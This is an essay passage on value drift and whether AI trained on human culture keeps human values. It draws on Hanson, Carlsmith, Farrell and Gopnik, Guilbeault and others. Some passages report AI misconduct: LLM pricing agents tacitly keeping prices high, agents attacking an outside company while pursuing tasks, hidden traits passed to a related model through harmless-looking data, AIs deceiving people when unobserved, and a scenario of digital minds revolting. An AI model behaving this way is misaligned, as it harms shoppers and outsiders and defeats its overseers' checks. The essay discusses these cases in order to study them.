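Hanson's post gives no figures for this history, but surveys support it for the past century. In 1924, the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd asked mothers in Muncie, Indiana, which traits they most wanted in their children. About half chose loyalty to the church, nearly half chose strict obedience, and about a quarter chose independence. When Theodore Caplow and colleagues repeated the question in 1978, fewer than a quarter chose loyalty to the church, fewer than a fifth chose obedience, and about three-quarters chose independence. Gallup found that Americans'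 approval of marriages between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021.

Both changes happened before ChatGPT and concern family, religion and authority, which people usually count among their deeper values. They show that a large change isn't automatically a loss. A Muncie mother of 1924 might have been appalled by her great-grandchildren's views on church, but few of those great-grandchildren would wish that she had been able to set their views in advance. Both changes took place in one country over less than a century, so they can't show that values could change without limit.

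Hanson tried out the argument in 2023 in recorded conversations with the AI researcher Katja Grace, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Frank Lantz condensed and reworded these conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so the speakers may have put things differently.

### Do core values stay the same?

In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggested that the values that change are mostly instrumental, meaning people hold them to get something else, while core values such as happiness persist. Hanson answered that the ancients didn't care much about happiness compared with people today. He also doubted that anybody can tell the two kinds of values apart. People don't know whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits, so they have little basis for complaining that an AI wants the right things for the wrong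 reasons.

Hanson used music as an example. You might accept the loss of a song as long as people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop as long as they still like music, and even the loss of music if they enjoyed something else that took as much skill. He said he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value, even if they can't say exactly what they value. She imagined a world in which a number in a ledger keeps rising and nobody experiences anything, and she was fairly sure it would lack what she cared about.

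Hanson thought such a world would be cheap to avoid. He said that if customers cared whether an AI had experiences, they would pay at least 5% more for one that did. Grace suspected that people might prefer assistants without experiences.

Grace's argument is stronger here. A mother may be unable to say exactly what makes a childhood good and still know that locking a child in a cellar is bad. Hanson's own account of values also helps her case. According to Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he said in a talk that when people discuss values, they often mean something that shifts, perhaps with their faction or the symbols they rally around, rather than the fixed anchors of their decisions. Teaching strict obedience and teaching independence could both have been ways to prepare a child for the jobs available at the time. If so, the Muncie mothers changed their methods more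 than their aims, and the survey is weaker evidence for Hanson than it looks.

### What would the ancients say?

Mowshowitz accepted that values had changed but thought past people would approve of much of the change on reflection. As Lantz paraphrases him, an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would get over the shock of the modern world, see a lot of good in it, and come to agree with the abolition of slavery. Hanson said they would still mind that modern people don't worship their gods or honour their family lines, talk back to authority, and care more about romance than about duty to family. Mowshowitz said some of the old values had been practical, and that someone who worshipped Apollo to get results would stop once he saw there was no need. Hanson replied that few people regard their attitudes to marriage, children or death as practical. He added that argument seldom changes values,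 because people mostly go along with changes in the world around them.

Hanson also suggested that people might grow to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt. But approval that comes from adapting falls short of approval on reflection, since the women who bound their daughters' feet had adapted to that custom too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be. But his main reply accepts Hanson's account of the history and questions what follows from it. Hanson likes to remind people that they are glad the Greeks didn't make them more Greek. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process produced their own values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had left their values alone, but leaving them alone would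 still have been a terrible mistake. It makes more sense to ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use this defence because he denies that reason had much to do with the changes. He seems to believe that the Greeks would still be horrified by our values after full reflection, and that we should interfere with our descendants as little as the Greeks interfered with us. If so, we should expect our descendants' values to horrify us even after full reflection. Carlsmith points out that anyone who accepts this and cares about the future has a reason to steer human values more, with or without AI.

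People can steer future values without freezing today's opinions if they leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith still feels uncomfortable about controlling what future people will value, and he credits Hanson with noticing that the same discomfort should apply to controlling AIs.

### Decades of change in months

Approval of interracial marriage rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. If values changed 50 times faster, the same shift would take about 15 months. If a decade brought a thousand years of change, it would take less than eight months. Many of the people who disapproved in 1958 had died by 2021, but nearly everyone survives 15 months, so a fast change leaves many more people living in a culture they reject.

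Aaronson told Hanson, in Lantz's paraphrase, that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if it eventually leads somewhere very strange. An abrupt takeover worries them more, he said, because they have little chance to influence what replaces them. Hanson replied that this may be a reason to slow all change, not a concern specific to AI. Elsewhere he has granted that faster change makes value drift worse for people who care about the coming decades but not much about the distant future. He thinks such people should judge how distant a future is by how much has changed rather than by the number of years.

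Calendar time does matter to people. Reformers needed a few decades to end foot-binding, and a campaign that long is little use against customs that change every year. A commenter on Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argued that humanity has perhaps a billion years ahead of it, so it could spend more than ten years working out which changes are desirable. According to Lantz, Hanson doubted that waiting would teach anyone much. He said that if engineers in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

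Hanson also told Mowshowitz that he didn't think change would happen faster than "we" could adapt. Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, and Hanson said he meant whoever the dominant actors in the economy are. He later added that the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could double every year and "we'd still be adapting". If the dominant actors are machines, a culture could meet Hanson's standard for adapting even while most people fail to keep up.

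### Does biology set limits?

In an online exchange about Hanson's views, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that human biology at least biases people strongly towards certain values, and that AI systems needn't share this bias. If so, people who worry about future agents with alien and bad values would be right to concentrate on AI. Another comment on Grace's post describes how biology might do this. The commenter argued that children mostly turn out well-behaved because the structure and growth of their brains limit what they can learn from an upbringing. The same upbringing could have quite different results in a machine.

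Hanson concedes that an AI could in principle have any values at all, but expects early AIs to take on roles close to human ones and inherit many human values. He sees no obvious limits on human values either. Genetic engineering could change people further, and so could emulations, or "ems", which are editable software copies of human brains.

The historical record partly supports Garfinkel. The Muncie mothers of 1924 and 1978 disagreed about what was good for children, but both groups wanted their children to do well, and it's hard to find a society in which parents generally didn't. Biology seems to limit what people care about more than how they act on it. Parents who bound their daughters' feet, for example, often thought they were securing a good marriage for them.

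Garfinkel also doubts that drifting values have driven history. The first farming societies became less equal and more accepting of slavery, but he thinks new technology and a new economy caused much of this, and that values changed in response. He guesses that without technological and economic change, societies in AD 1000 would have differed from those of 10,000 BC less than half as much as they did. Another participant pointed to vegetarianism, which has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Both could be right, since Garfinkel accepts that such differences can last a long time. If Garfinkel is right about the main cause, AI may change values more by changing how people make a living than by anything chatbots write.

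Carlsmith asks whether the usual arguments for fearing AI's values also give us reason to fear human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, argues that human value is fragile. A powerful machine with nearly all of our values but not our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated forever. More generally, two sets of values that agree in ordinary life can lead to different outcomes when someone with enormous power pursues each of them to the limit.

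Carlsmith notes that this also happens between people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss. Utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible agree on most everyday matters with those who care only about preventing suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with joy and the second would empty it. Carlsmith considers it a convenient assumption, which nobody has defended, that people would agree after enough reflection because they have similar bodies, genes and ways of growing up.

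On this account, human drift and AI values differ in degree, and nobody knows how large a difference is safe. The comparison can also be reassuring about AI. Carlsmith believes that many humans with great power would make a far better future than the fragility argument implies. If people can differ from one another without ruining the future, some AIs might be able to differ from people just as safely.

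In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises a related argument from a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that knowing how evolution or training formed a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. This is true of humans too. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, which for most of history led to children. With contraception, many people have few children or none, and Hanson has come to see this as a sign that culture is failing.

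### Cultural drift

Hanson's writing about culture has become much gloomier in the past few years, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which followed an interview with him. He still thinks large changes in values are normal, but he now believes the process behind them has broken down, and he doesn't blame AI for the breakdown.

Hanson explains the theory in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*. A few centuries ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and each could change in its own way. They often made mistakes, but they lived so close to subsistence that they soon suffered for them through famine, disease or invasion. Some changes in a culture come from this kind of selection. Others come from responses that past selection built into people, such as the ways their behavior can change when they are crowded or rich. Hanson calls everything else drift,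 because there is no particular reason to think it helps a culture survive.

He believes that three things have made drift dangerous. Cultures change faster from within, partly because people now admire activists who set out to change them. Selection has weakened because wealth, health and peace keep badly adapted cultures alive. Variety has also shrunk as peasant cultures merged into nations and the world's elites came to share one culture. He is concerned with norms and marks of status, not with songs and technology, which one person can change alone. One person can't try out a society in which everybody marries at 20.

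His small-scale example is companies, whose cultures tend to decay even though managers can fire people and stand to make a fortune by fixing the problem. Industries still improve, mostly because better companies replace bad ones, but a single world culture has no competitor to replace it.

The theory is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that in each generation a community's working custom turns into a harmful one with probability *d*. A community with a harmful custom adopts a working one from its neighbours, or loses its place to them, with probability *s*. The share of communities with working customs then settles at:

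share that work = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

If drift (*d*) is 0.1 and selection (*s*) is 0.3, the share is 75%. If drift doubles to 0.2 and selection falls to 0.05, the share drops to 20%. A world with only one culture is worse off, because that culture has no neighbours to learn from. With *d* at 0.2, the chance that its custom never goes wrong in ten generations is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

This leaves out people who notice that a custom is harmful and campaign to end it. Hanson distrusts such campaigns because activists mostly don't aim at what would help their culture survive, but it took activists to end foot-binding.

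His main evidence for drift is falling fertility. He expects the population to shrink and innovation to slow almost to a stop. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he estimates that a little more than half a century's worth of progress at earlier rates remains. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reports that he expects the descendants of religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, to repopulate the earth over the several hundred years after that. The roughly 400,000 Amish would reach a billion in about 226 years if they kept doubling every 20 years, as Hanson says they do now. That would require 11 generations in a row to have large families and keep their children in the faith.

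Critics doubt both the forecast and its meaning. Hanson relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who wrote that his own results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that AI could also do the work of the missing researchers if it becomes cheap enough in time. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds him too pessimistic about that, and recent progress in AI makes his doubts harder to defend.

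*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* makes a more basic objection, that if the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be doing exactly what it is supposed to do, so it's unclear from whose point of view this would be bad. Hanson replied in the comments that people would lose things they value about their culture, and that Romans who loved theirs should likewise have wanted to prevent its fall. He added that the fall of a global culture would probably do widespread damage.

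This is a reasonable answer, but it means that whether a culture survives is separate from whether it is good for people. A woman who wanted two children and had two may be better off than her great-grandmother, who had nine because she had no choice. A culture that serves its members well could still die out because of low fertility, while one that makes its members miserable may last for centuries if they have enough children.

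### Would digital minds bring selection back?

Hanson thinks AI might fix the problem. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he considers AIs and ems that can do any job a person can. If the law allowed it, their owners could copy them faster than the economy grows, and the wages of these digital minds would fall until they barely covered running costs. Poverty and war would then select against bad cultures among them, as they once did among peasants. He is less sure that their cultures would be varied, because cheap communication would push them towards one culture, though different groups might handle the transition from humans differently. He sees no reason to expect their cultures to drift much faster or slower than ours.

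He worries that frightened humans will control digital minds so tightly that they can't form cultures of their own. He argues that everybody would then go on drifting until the digital minds revolted, with bad results for humans. He considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs, even if the digital minds changed much faster.

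One commenter objected that it should be easy to prevent poverty and disease in a virtual world. But even if Hanson is right about selection, it would favour cultures that keep digital minds running, as it may have favoured TerraLingua's breeding quotas. Selection would favour human health only to the extent that those minds needed healthy humans. Digital minds would also reshape the markets that selected them, so what those markets favour could move further from anything people need.

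Hanson can accept this because he thinks of AIs as descendants. Lantz paraphrases him as comparing them to grandchildren who inherit property and use it in ways their grandparents didn't intend. Hanson argued that favouring biological minds over artificial ones is like favouring people on Earth over those who leave for space, since both loyalties would stop one's own line from growing. Mowshowitz said that he did favour humans and was right to. Evolution can't settle the disagreement, because a loyalty that helps a lineage spread isn't necessarily worth having. For someone who doesn't regard AIs as family, a thriving culture of digital minds doesn't make up for a culture that has stopped serving people.

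### Change under a constraint

Hanson's history is a good answer to anyone who thinks that every large change in values is a catastrophe. Few people would want to return to the marriage norms of 1958. Critics of AI can't object to a new value just because earlier generations would have hated it. They need to explain how change that comes through AI is different.

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the difference is that in all of Hanson's examples, people carried the new values and had to live with them. Suppose a family's recipes have changed in every generation and nobody has gone hungry. Based on that record, you could reasonably trust the next cook who eats with everyone else, but you would have much less reason to trust a cook who never eats.

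Hanson could reply that cultures had already lost most of their protection against harmful customs before AI. But his theory is about selection between communities. People who pass on a harmful custom still suffer from it and can still decide to stop, as Chinese families did. If Hanson is right that wealth and peace have removed most of the selection between communities, this second protection matters more, and AI could weaken it.

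Hanson's later theory also limits his earlier objection. If recent changes in human values are dangerous because selection no longer checks them, then the process behind a change matters as well as its size. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about the past and still fear AI more than ordinary change, without being prejudiced against AI. How much more they should fear it depends partly on what AI picks up from the people it learns from. An AI without human needs may still make things people value if it has learned what they like and cares whether they enjoy it, just as a cook who never eats may still make good food.

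## Whether AI made from human culture carries human values

Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and people then rate their answers. A culture passed on through such models might keep its human values, because nearly everything in it would have come from people. Several scholars argue that AI is continuous with human culture, but their arguments give less reason to expect human values to persist than one might hope.

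### A technology like print or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are a new way for people to use what others have learned, like writing and libraries before them, and that it is a mistake to treat them as intelligent agents. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter deals indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They consider the chatbot's personality a storytelling device, like Peter Rabbit's. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas get from one mind to another.

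In this account, an LLM summarises written culture and lets people rework the summary, for example by turning an ornate speech into plain language. Market prices also summarise what millions of people know and want, and lose most of the detail. A drought, a strike and a fashion for sourdough may all affect the cost of flour, but a baker only needs to know the price. Election results and government statistics are similar summaries.

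Farrell and his co-authors think that people create new beliefs and values, which technologies such as AI then pass on and organise. They accept that an artificial system might one day create beliefs and values too, but in March 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from doing so. AlphaGo had already found moves that no human would have played, so machines can at least invent strategies, but people decided that Go was worth playing.

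If this view is right, it makes more sense to ask who owns a model, what its summary leaves out and who gains from the omission than to ask what the model wants, since it has no more wants than a printing press. Such omissions can do great damage. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble that led to the 2008 crisis was building. LLMs are most accurate about situations common in their training data, so a culture that relied on them could neglect people who seldom write anything down, such as small children or patients with dementia.

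In *AI as Social Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi write that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies replaced more intimate ways of living with vast systems that are "regularly indifferent, and sometimes inimical" to what particular people want. A market made up entirely of people can still ruin a town. So even if AI is as human in origin as a market, the culture it helps to make could stop serving people.

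People learned to limit the harm from earlier technologies, through editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and his co-authors stress that all of these took long and deliberate effort. If Duvenaud is right that states have treated people well because they needed them, protections against harm from AI may be harder to win.

### Children and products

Hanson reaches a more hopeful conclusion by treating future AIs as agents with values of their own. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of one's descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. Developers want AIs that can share a world with people, so they give them tendencies to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. When those AIs help build better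 ones, they will tend to pass these tendencies on.

A machine that acts as if it values friendship may not value it. Hanson's answer, as Lantz paraphrases it, is that adults raise children by putting them in situations where they have to act as if they shared adult values, and eventually they do. Hanson said developers had already made ChatGPT care about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars*. Katja Grace replied that it could pretend to care, briefly. Hanson said its descendants would really care, and would carry on human quarrels such as Plato against Aristotle indefinitely.

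*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the comparison between AIs and children. It cites the Soviet attempt to produce a selfless New Soviet Man, which failed because human nature kept reasserting itself. An upbringing works on drives that a child already has, and even cruelty and kindness depend on predispositions in the human brain. An AI raised in the same way might turn out neither cruel nor kind.

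This is a good objection to the idea that upbringing is enough, but an LLM doesn't start its upbringing as a blank slate either. By the time developers begin to shape its character, it has learned from millions of stories what people call cruel and kind. It probably needs much less teaching than a mind that had never encountered these ideas. But it may understand kindness without being moved by it, as a good con artist does.

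A column from the Association for Psychological Science argues that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children, who share their parents' values but can also change or reject them. If AIs resemble children in this respect too, we should expect them to inherit human values and then alter them. Hanson accepts this and thinks we should let them. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI culture would start with human values, but not that it would keep them.

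He also expects the market to keep AI close to human values. In his earlier essay for Quillette, he argues that the companies that make AIs and the customers who use them roughly choose the values the AIs act on. These companies and customers bear most of the consequences when an AI misbehaves, so they have good reason to test it often, including in unusual situations. He grants that AIs might deceive people when they can get away with it, but says the same of humans, and argues that law and social disapproval restrain humans more than ingrained morality does.

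However, other people may not share the customer's values. A shop that buys an AI to set its prices wants profit. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research in which LLM pricing agents competed in repeated rounds and kept prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. This works because a seller who undercuts a rival today can expect the rival to undercut it tomorrow, so both do better by leaving prices high. Such an AI serves its owner well, but shoppers pay higher prices.

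Even when the user is the customer, people may buy what they would not endorse on reflection, as the preference for a flattering chatbot suggests. Hanson would extend liability law to failures that hurt outsiders more than the companies involved. But a court would have much more trouble assessing a slow change in what people expect of their friends than working out what a group of shoppers overpaid, because the harm would not happen on a particular day and perhaps nobody could prove a loss.

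### How one author can hold both views

James Evans co-wrote both the paper that compares large models to print and the one in which Guilbeault and colleagues call AI a partly alien coordinating substrate. A substrate is something that other activity runs on, as trade runs on money. Guilbeault and colleagues have in mind AI systems that draft people's messages, settle their disputes and decide what gets their attention. If two neighbours let their assistants negotiate over a fence, the assistants' leanings will affect which settlements they consider. The assistants might find a compromise the neighbours would have missed, or give up a gate that one neighbour cared about but had never mentioned.

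The two views are compatible because one is mainly about what the models are made from and the other about what they do once they are part of social life. Prices, for example, come entirely from human decisions, but they can force a factory to close even when nobody wanted it to. Guilbeault and his co-authors cite the earlier paper with approval and agree that AI is closer to a market than to a person. They also think LLMs are valuable for measuring human culture in the aggregate. They admit that this is in tension with their claim that the effects of AI on human life "cannot be inferred from how well it imitates us", and say they hold both views deliberately.

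We can expect some strangeness partly because the models have no bodies. Vision models' judgements of colour similarity differ systematically from people's, and language models predict smells better when researchers add information about molecular chemistry. Much of what people value has to do with pain, warmth, hunger or tiredness, which LLMs learn about mostly from descriptions. The paper leaves open whether more varied data will close the gap.

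The two papers differ on where values can originate. In the first, people create values and technology transmits them. The second describes AI systems that could pass one another preferences that no person could read. If that became common, some values might originate with machines, and the comparison with print would no longer hold.

### What a model's answers can tell us

Researchers can give a model the questions from a cross-national survey and see which country's respondents it answers most like. But its answers depend on what kind of person it is asked to answer as. Guilbeault and colleagues review studies in which researchers asked LLMs to answer as a person of a given gender, race, income or party. The models' responses to surveys and experimental games captured more than 80% of the variance in real participants' responses. In another study, GPT-3, trained only on text written before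 COVID, predicted the arguments Republicans and Democrats would later make about vaccine mandates.

A single model can therefore generate text expressing value systems that contradict each other. It represents groups better than individuals, because it learns general patterns and loses much of the variety within each group. A survey of the model with no role assigned measures only its default. That default still matters a great deal, since many users will never ask for anything else. Signs of a default appeared in the experiment where AI suggestions pulled Indian writers towards Western styles, and in the models that left religion out of practical advice.

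A value system also has to hang together. Suppose a model would rather save a museum than a forest, and a forest than a football club, but would rather save the club than the museum. Its choices go round in a circle, so no ranking could explain them. If a model answered the three questions by tossing a coin, there would be eight equally likely sets of answers, and two of them would be circles:

2 ÷ 8 = 25%

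A model that produces circles in far fewer than a quarter of such trios is choosing with some consistency, but that doesn't necessarily mean it has values. If the researcher always lists the options in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first, it will never produce a circle. This kind of bias is a real risk, since single agents in the naming game preferred the letter A when nothing depended on the choice. Researchers can guard against it by swapping the order of the options and rewording them.

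Mazeika and colleagues (2025), whose work Guilbeault and his co-authors cite, found that larger models are more likely to arrive independently at similar values. This fits the idea that models pick up something real in human culture. But the models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways, so they could agree for reasons that have little to do with what most people want. Agreement can also hide errors. If ten popular models make the same mistake about what old people need, a user who checks one against another will find nothing wrong.

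Consistency can likewise be good or bad. A miser's preferences are very consistent, and the more consistent a model's leanings are, the less they will cancel out across its many conversations.

### Answers and actions

Economic games test more than surveys do, because the model has to make a decision. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split some money and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject it, and then neither gets anything. Guilbeault and his co-authors report that LLMs cooperate more than people do in such games and often reject unfair offers. But in openly competitive games, LLMs come closer than people do to the selfish play that economic theory predicts.

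They also do badly at Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to end up in the same place but prefer different places. People often solve such problems through a shared sense of what is customary or obvious. In this game the models struggle with custom itself, although they have read more about human customs than any person could.

The values in these results are all familiar, including fairness, generosity and self-interest, but their balance differs from the usual human one, so the results don't fit a simple account of either inherited human values or alien ones. The games are also only partly a test of behaviour, because a model loses nothing when it gives away imaginary money and may simply be writing what people would expect a fair person to write.

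The gap between what AI says and what it does is easier to see when it is working toward a goal. A chatbot can explain why companies shouldn't fix prices, yet pricing agents built on LLMs can still keep prices high. The agents on Moltbook wrote many more friendly posts about people than hostile ones, but in July, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while trying to do better at tasks that were extremely difficult or even impossible. These were different agents in different circumstances, so the contrast doesn't show that any one model was hypocritical, but nobody could have predicted the attack from the friendly posts.

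People also fail to do what they say they will. We can roughly predict when, because we know laziness, temptation and fear from our own lives. We are less able to predict when a model will act differently from what it says. To find out whether a model values privacy, researchers could ask it about privacy and then give it an office task that it could finish sooner by reading a colleague's personal email. They would need to vary the deadline, the reward and whether anyone seemed to be watching. If the model left the email alone in all of these conditions, that would be much better evidence than its answer.

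### Which human values?

Human writing records nearly everything people have valued, including much that most people now find appalling. Historians may soon consult models trained only on texts from the past. One trained on what Americans had published by 1850 would have learned human values, and it could write a fluent defence of slavery. An AI that learned from human culture therefore may not have learned the values we would endorse on reflection.

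Current models also pick up parts of human culture that few people would defend. Guilbeault and his co-authors describe how stereotypes about gender and age in online text, images and video predict biases in the way LLMs write and judge CVs. An employer who relied on such a model could turn down a well-qualified older woman without anyone at the company intending to discriminate.

Even a perfectly accurate record of what people think doesn't determine what a model should say. Imagine that 60% of people believe a widowed father should move in with his daughter and 40% believe he should keep his own home. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would recommend moving in 60% of the time, while one that always gave the most common answer would recommend it every time. The second model's advice would always express a widely held human value, but it would never reflect the view of the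 other 40%. A better model might ask what the father wants, which expresses a different value, and someone at the company has to decide to train for it.

Such decisions can have side effects. Guilbeault and his co-authors cite a 2026 study by Kim, Street, Rocca and colleagues on models whose claims to be conscious had been suppressed. Those models also came to portray humans as less free and less able to direct their own lives than humans consider themselves to be. Developers might well want a chatbot to stop claiming that it has feelings, since such claims have helped draw some users into delusions, but they presumably don't want it to portray people as less free. This side effect matters because how free people are affects how much we blame them and how far we let them decide for themselves.

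Farrell and his co-authors are more hopeful that design could preserve variety. They suggest building groups of models that represent different perspectives and letting them argue, which might produce new combinations or reveal gaps in what people know. A user with a hard family decision could then hear the case for both answers. This would keep more of human culture in circulation, but someone would still have to choose which perspectives to include.

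### After the first generation

Hanson's claim that AIs will tend to pass human traits on has to hold many times in a row. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a particular value has a 95% chance of surviving each time one generation of AI shapes the next. The chance that it survives 20 generations without a break is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on a value, the value has about an 82% chance of lasting 20 generations. It is much more likely to last if people notice when it has gone and restore it. As in the cultural drift example, if each generation had a 5% chance of losing the value and a 20% chance of regaining it once lost, it would be present about 80% of the time in the long run. So inheritance depends heavily on whether anyone is checking. Without checks, a chain of learners may lose what it started with and come to reflect the learners' own leanings,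 as the work on iterated learning shows.

People currently do much of this checking without realizing it, through the everyday selection of machine-written text that *Technohybridism* describes. A teacher who throws away callous AI feedback makes it slightly less likely that a future model will learn from it.

But people can only discard what they recognise. Guilbeault and his co-authors describe experiments on subliminal learning by Alex Cloud and colleagues (2026), in which a "teacher" model with a particular preference or harmful tendency produced data with no apparent connection to that trait, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the data acquired the trait, even after strict filtering to remove any reference to it. The effect occurs only when the two models start out the same or very similar, but companies often use one of their models to help train a closely related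 one.

This weakens the comparison with print. A censor could find out what was in a book by reading it, but a developer could read every number in such a dataset without knowing what a model would learn from it. The experiments show that if a model acquired an unwanted value, from people or by accident, a closely related model could pick it up from data that looked harmless. They don't show models developing values of their own, because Cloud's team planted the traits.

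How often companies check their AI also matters. Farrell and Shalizi note that the largest models cost so much to train that companies update them only at long intervals, while the models that choose advertisements and posts can change much faster. A company can test each new LLM before release and correct the problems it finds. Between releases, agents that keep notes and learn from one another could go through many generations, as the families in TerraLingua did. Testing the model they all run on would not reveal what they had taught each other since its release.

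## How to tell whether a culture still serves human concerns

A company can test a model against standards that people already hold, but a whole culture is harder to test because the people judging it learned their standards from it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a main source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. People from one of those cultures might criticize ours for disrespecting parents, and we would criticize theirs for its lack of choice. A population could therefore approve of a culture that serves it badly, and a poll would not reveal the problem.

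*Memetic Capture*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, bases its whole argument on how hard it is to notice when a culture stops serving people. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but a culture that drifts away from what is good for them also changes what they want, so they may never feel a loss. The paper defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents gradually take over how communities produce, select, pass on and argue about culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and people can no longer recognise what has happened. Sahoo concludes that boycotts, public consultations and elections won't be enough, because they all depend on somebody noticing a loss.

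This makes the claim hard to test, because people's complaints about AI culture would be evidence of harm, and their contentment might be evidence of capture. Anyone can use the same argument against any change. A minister in Muncie in 1978 could have said that modern life had corrupted the mothers who no longer cared about loyalty to the church, and cited their peace of mind as evidence of how badly it had corrupted them.

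The definition also fits the paper's main example poorly. *Memetic Capture* calls Sydney a small-scale case, but people plainly recognised that something was wrong, since newspapers covered Sydney, and Microsoft soon limited its conversations. People often notice such problems, as when viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait. Most people in the Elon University poll would still rather talk with friends and family than with AI. Concealment probably varies in degree and is strongest when a change is slow and pleasant.

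Defenders of the claim can make it testable by saying in advance what they would need to see in a contented society to accept that nothing has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues take a step toward this by arguing that we can study how a culture affects people's welfare even if it formed their preferences.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers were debating how to think about contented people in bad situations long before chatbots existed. The best-known account is Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If a just society is one that gives people what they want, the fox loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls wants of this kind adaptive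 preferences. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster thinks people form them unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

Elster opens the chapter with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that the fox would be a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire instead of fooling himself about the grapes. The same distinction applies to people who use AI companions. A lonely man who tells himself that friends always let you down is deceiving himself, as the fox did. Another man may know what friends are like and be happy to see his twice a year.

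In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for public policy. She starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everybody should be able to do or be, and accepts that many women throughout history haven't wanted some of them. She tries to avoid paternalism by asking governments to make these things possible without requiring anyone to do them. On this view, a woman who is denied the vote is deprived even if she has learned not to want it, but a woman who can vote and doesn't is not deprived. Nussbaum admits that her idea of choice assumes more critical reasoning than many people use in their lives.

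Her critics think that adapting is often sensible. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if such preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. A violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has adapted, and nobody would want to reverse that change. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, considers many adaptive preferences fully rational and separates the good ones from the bad by how the person who has them appraises them. Some people who seem to have adapted may not have. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning may still prefer to call a friend, but have no friend who is awake.

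People's wants are always shaped by something, so critics who object that AI has shaped what people want must also find a fault in the new wants or in the way AI produced them. Institutions already make such judgements. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the examples of bioethicists, who distinguish a patient's own wishes from those that coercion or illness has produced, and public health campaigns that try to change people's preferences about smoking.

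### One town and four standards

Imagine a town where most people spend their evenings with AI companions and see their friends a few times a year. When somebody dies, an AI reads the person's messages, writes the service and composes the songs. Mourners find these funerals more moving than the old kind, and nine residents in ten say they are happy with their lives.

The town is doing very well by the standard of present satisfaction. This standard is easy to apply and doesn't let outsiders overrule people about their own lives, but it doesn't distinguish the violinist from the fox. Companies that aim at satisfaction can also raise it by changing what their customers want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that an AI that optimises for a person's current preferences may shift or manipulate them. For example, an AI companion could score well by teaching its user to expect very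 little from other people.

Objective welfare covers things that are good for people whether or not they ask for them, such as health, long life and freedom from violence. Suppose the residents live as long as people elsewhere and are less often depressed, but a third of them can't name anyone who would drive them to hospital. Whoever evaluates the culture has to decide whether that matters when the AI can order a car. Under Nussbaum's approach, the test is whether a resident *could* have close friends if she wanted them. She might not be able to, even though no one forbids it, because everybody else is at home with an AI companion. A survey of residents' own choices would miss this.

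The test of reflective endorsement is whether people would still approve if they had full information and time to think. The residents might learn that the company designed the companions to make goodbyes difficult, or that every eulogy draws on the same few dozen phrases. If they still approved, that would be good evidence that the culture serves their concerns. But they would be judging it with habits of thought they learned in the town, and perhaps with their companions' help.

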